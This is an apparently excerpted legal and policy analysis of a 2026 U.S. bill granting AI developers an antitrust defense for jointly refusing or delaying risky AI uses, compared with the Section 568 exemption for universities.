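One senator and one representative from each party introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on July 23, 2026. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, describes the bill as a "targeted affirmative defense" for AI developers that cooperate on security. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from the office of Jim Banks, the other Senate sponsor, presents it as protection against Chinese espionage.

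The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) is much broader than espionage. It lists six "covered" risks:

1. China, Russia, Iran or North Korea steals, distills, weaponizes, develops or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
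3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or makes its operators lose control of it, with a significant effect on security or public health likely.
4. AI substantially weakens the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor, restrict or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the outcomes above.
6. AI is open to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or serves one of the four countries.

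The bill's information-sharing provision would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about a listed risk. Its joint-limits provision would protect agreements to reduce a listed risk by "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. A refusal standard would have to rely on the joint-limits provision. Sponsors and critics have mostly discussed delays, but the provision's language on limiting the use of AI fits a refusal at least as well.

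The information-sharing provision does not permit price fixing, market allocation or boycotting. The bill does not repeat these prohibitions in the joint-limits provision, presumably because an agreement to withhold AI could easily count as a boycott or an output restriction. A joint refusal could therefore be lawful even if a court would otherwise find it illegal per se.

Before starting a restriction, developers would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the specific risk and the restriction's scope. The bill sets no waiting period and does not require the department's approval, so developers could begin refusing customers the same day they filed. The department could not release the notice to the public, so a customer turned away by every developer might not learn why until it sued.

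In court, the developers would have to prove it more likely than not that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. The bill allows other purposes only if they make up no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action. Companies that receive information from a competitor must also have reasonable internal controls on other uses of that information.

The bill's requirement of an exclusive purpose could hurt developers that prepared for a rule-of-reason case. In such a case, it would help them to argue that their refusal keeps other customers willing to buy AI, but that argument would also suggest that they had a commercial purpose. Emails about protecting sales might therefore help them show a benefit to competition but disqualify them from the bill's exemption.

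A developer that failed to prove its defense could owe much more than its own share. Each participant in an antitrust conspiracy can be liable for the entire award, and the Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff* (1981) that federal antitrust law gives it no right to make the others contribute. If four developers kept the exemption and the fifth lost it, the fifth might have to pay all 300.

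The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop the agreement. The exemption would not prevent this if the developers failed to meet their burden of proof, or if the Attorney General showed that their actions were reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. For example, leakage might increase the risk if American developers refused a type of request and most of the affected customers switched to a downloadable Chinese model with weaker safeguards.

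### Testing the bill on two refusals

Suppose the developers agree that their models will not give instructions for making a dangerous virus spread more easily, and a drug company that wanted this help for vaccine research sues. The agreement addresses the listed risk of biological weapons and limits how people may use AI, so the bill would protect the developers if they had notified the Justice Department and could prove their purpose.

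The protection would weaken as the refusal became broader. A rule that blocked all questions about viruses would also block much ordinary medical work, and the drug company could argue that most of the blocked work had nothing to do with weapons. If the developers also sold a special biology model that customers could use instead, the company would have good reason to suspect a commercial purpose. Describing the refused work narrowly in the notice would help the developers show what they were trying to prevent.

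The Attorney General would find it harder to block the rule just because it slowed medical research. Only the listed AI risks count under the bill's test for an injunction, so a delayed vaccine for a natural disease would not.

The bill does not cover the dossier job if a US agency or an ordinary American company wants the dossiers. Compiling lawfully purchased records involves no unauthorized access, and it does not build one of the listed weapons, disrupt infrastructure or weaken anyone's control over AI. The developers would therefore have no exemption even if they sent the Justice Department an accurate notice.

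| Refused work | Closest listed risk | Protection under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a more transmissible virus | Biological weapons | Likely, after notice and proof of purpose |
| Dossiers on Americans for a US agency | None | None |
| The same dossiers for a Chinese agency | Use of AI by a covered nation | Possible, if they significantly threaten national security |
| Fully autonomous weapons for the US military | Loss of control over AI | Doubtful, since the list of weapons leaves them out |

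The dossiers for a Chinese agency could contain the same information about the same people, so privacy doesn't affect the result. The bill would do little to help developers that jointly refused the two uses Anthropic rejected in its dispute with the Department of War.

The bill therefore gives the most protection where developers least need a joint rule, because making a biological weapon is already a crime. A joint rule could still be useful if it covered lawful research that would also help an attacker. Congress would have to add a seventh risk, such as surveillance of whole populations, to protect a refusal to compile dossiers. Lawmakers who want government agencies to keep buying personal records would probably oppose that addition.

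### The attempt to use the defense bill

Congress passes a defense policy bill almost every year, so lawmakers often try to attach to it proposals that would struggle to pass on their own. In June 2026, Representative Bob Latta, later a sponsor of the July bill, offered an early version of the exemption in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), apparently for the House defense bill.

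Latta's June amendment listed nearly the same six risks as the July bill but gave developers less protection. It covered companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate "strategies" for limiting AI, while the July bill also covers agreements. Under the amendment, developers could have discussed a joint refusal, but they could not have been sure that they were allowed to promise to carry it out.

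The June version also gave enforcers more power. Developers had to notify both the FTC and the Justice Department, and they lost their immunity if either agency determined that they were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July bill leaves out the FTC and requires the Attorney General to prove a different point to a court. Leaving out the FTC matters because its chairman turned out to be suspicious of an exemption.

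Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on September 17 that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier that year. Gold described the exemption as something they had sought, so it had apparently been dropped during negotiations by then. Congress had not finished the bill in early December, so senators could still restore the exemption, though it is unclear whether they have tried.

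The separate bill has moved no faster. The House and Senate versions each went to their chamber's Judiciary Committee the day they were introduced, and there is no sign that either committee has voted. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors for the House version.

### The dispute over an exemption

The Just Security article makes the most detailed case for the bill. The legal scholars who wrote it are not neutral, because they helped develop an earlier proposal at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors and supports the bill. They argue that the law is too uncertain for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at a rival. A lawyer may have to study the facts of each exchange, and busy researchers may decide not to ask for approval.

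They accept that agency guidance would be a good first step but say it would not be enough, because it would not bind private plaintiffs or stop claims under state law. They cite the cybersecurity act as a precedent for an exemption from Congress. They concede that the act may not have changed much about what companies could lawfully do, but credit it with making the law far clearer. This is good reason to expect an exemption to help with sharing information about threats. It is weaker evidence that one would help with joint limits on AI, where Congress would be permitting conduct that courts might otherwise condemn.

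Amodei's September essay, which called for a slowdown and requested a narrow waiver for safety conversations, drew much more attention to the question. Ferguson responded three days later, saying that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption let established companies stop competing with one another. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

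Other officials took the same position. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" and want rules for safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

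Ferguson's objection is serious when applied to a slowdown. If the leading companies all released new models more slowly, each could keep its customers while spending less on research, and expensive regulations could stop a newcomer from taking advantage of the slower pace. The objection is weaker against a refusal to compile dossiers, because the signatories would give up a fee and an outsider could do the job without matching their best models. It would become serious again if the standard required testing that only large developers could afford.

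Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, has claimed that AI developers don't need an antitrust exemption to work together on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, also thinks developers have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection.

Those who say AI developers need no antitrust exemption are probably right about much ordinary safety work, such as publishing test methods or testing one another's released models. But the Supreme Court has not decided how to treat a promise to refuse paying customers. A company that says it needs no exemption also risks having plaintiffs quote the remark against it, as they did in *Buist v. Anthropic*.

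The U.S. Chamber of Commerce found in November that most of the antitrust experts it consulted opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One thought a business review letter would suit the issue well but wished for "more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better". Another worried that new technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, and noted that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily.

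That flexibility is also a weakness, because developers may spend years building their products around guidance that a new administration then withdraws. The FTC withdrew the 2000 guidelines after 24 years without replacing them. One expert opposed an exemption and favored regulating AI in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they could not be relied on to prevent the risks themselves. Lina Khan, who led the FTC when it withdrew the guidelines, also wants Congress to legislate rather than trust the companies' promises.

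Whether agency guidance would be enough depends on what the developers want to do. If they want to exchange warnings about hackers, a clear statement from the agencies would remove most of the doubt, because few private plaintiffs could show that the warnings had harmed them. But if the developers jointly refuse to serve a customer, that customer has an obvious loss, and the agencies cannot stop it from suing. Only Congress or the Supreme Court can change the Court's rule that safety alone does not justify a restraint.

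### How a condition became a lawsuit

An exemption can create new problems, as it did for a group of American universities. After the Justice Department sued MIT and the Ivy League over their joint financial-aid rules, Congress wrote an exemption into Section 568 of the Improving America's Schools Act of 1994. It allowed universities to agree to give aid only to students who needed it, use a common application form and adopt common principles for measuring need. They could also exchange limited information about students through an independent third party.

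Congress limited the exemption to universities that admitted all their students on a "need-blind" basis, without considering whether an applicant could pay. About two dozen universities eventually joined a group named after Section 568 and developed a shared method for calculating what families could afford.

In January 2022, former students sued sixteen universities, later adding a seventeenth. They alleged that at least nine had not been need-blind, because some had favored the children of wealthy donors and some had considered applicants' finances when choosing from the waiting list. If so, the exemption did not apply, and the shared method was an agreement between competitors about what to charge.

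The universities replied that favoring a donor's child was not the same as penalizing a poor applicant. They also disputed whether one university's admissions practices could remove the others' protection. The Justice Department supported the students on that point, telling the court that the exemption did not cover an agreement between need-blind universities and universities that were not. In August 2022 the judge let the case proceed. The exemption expired the following month, and Congress did not renew it.

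By early 2025, twelve of the seventeen universities had settled for a total of about $320 million without admitting they had broken the law. The other five, including MIT, were still fighting the case. No court had found that the universities broke the condition, but the dispute over it had kept them in litigation for three years.

The condition hurt the universities because it depended on facts about each university that the others could not control or easily check. The July 2026 bill has the same weakness. A developer can confirm that a rival signed the notice to the Justice Department, but it cannot know whether the rival's executives had another purpose. If each of the five developers had an independent 95% chance of proving good faith and an exclusive purpose, the chance that all five would succeed would be only 77%. Protection under the bill seems to depend on each company's own actions,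 but a court might decide, as the Justice Department did about the universities, that no member of an agreement is protected if one member fails to qualify.

Congress could reduce the danger by choosing conditions that a third party can verify. It could require developers to publish the refused task, file a notice, let an independent tester check compliance, and leave customers free to use developers outside the agreement. It could also state that one developer's breach does not expose the others to liability unless they knew about it. Proof of an exclusive purpose would then matter less, because a rule that met those conditions would be harder to use as a cover for raising prices.

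Developers that relied on such an exemption would still need to plan for its expiration. When Section 568 expired, the universities' group dissolved within weeks. A refusal standard could include a clause that suspends the joint promise the day its legal protection lapses. Each developer would then decide alone whether to take the dossier job.
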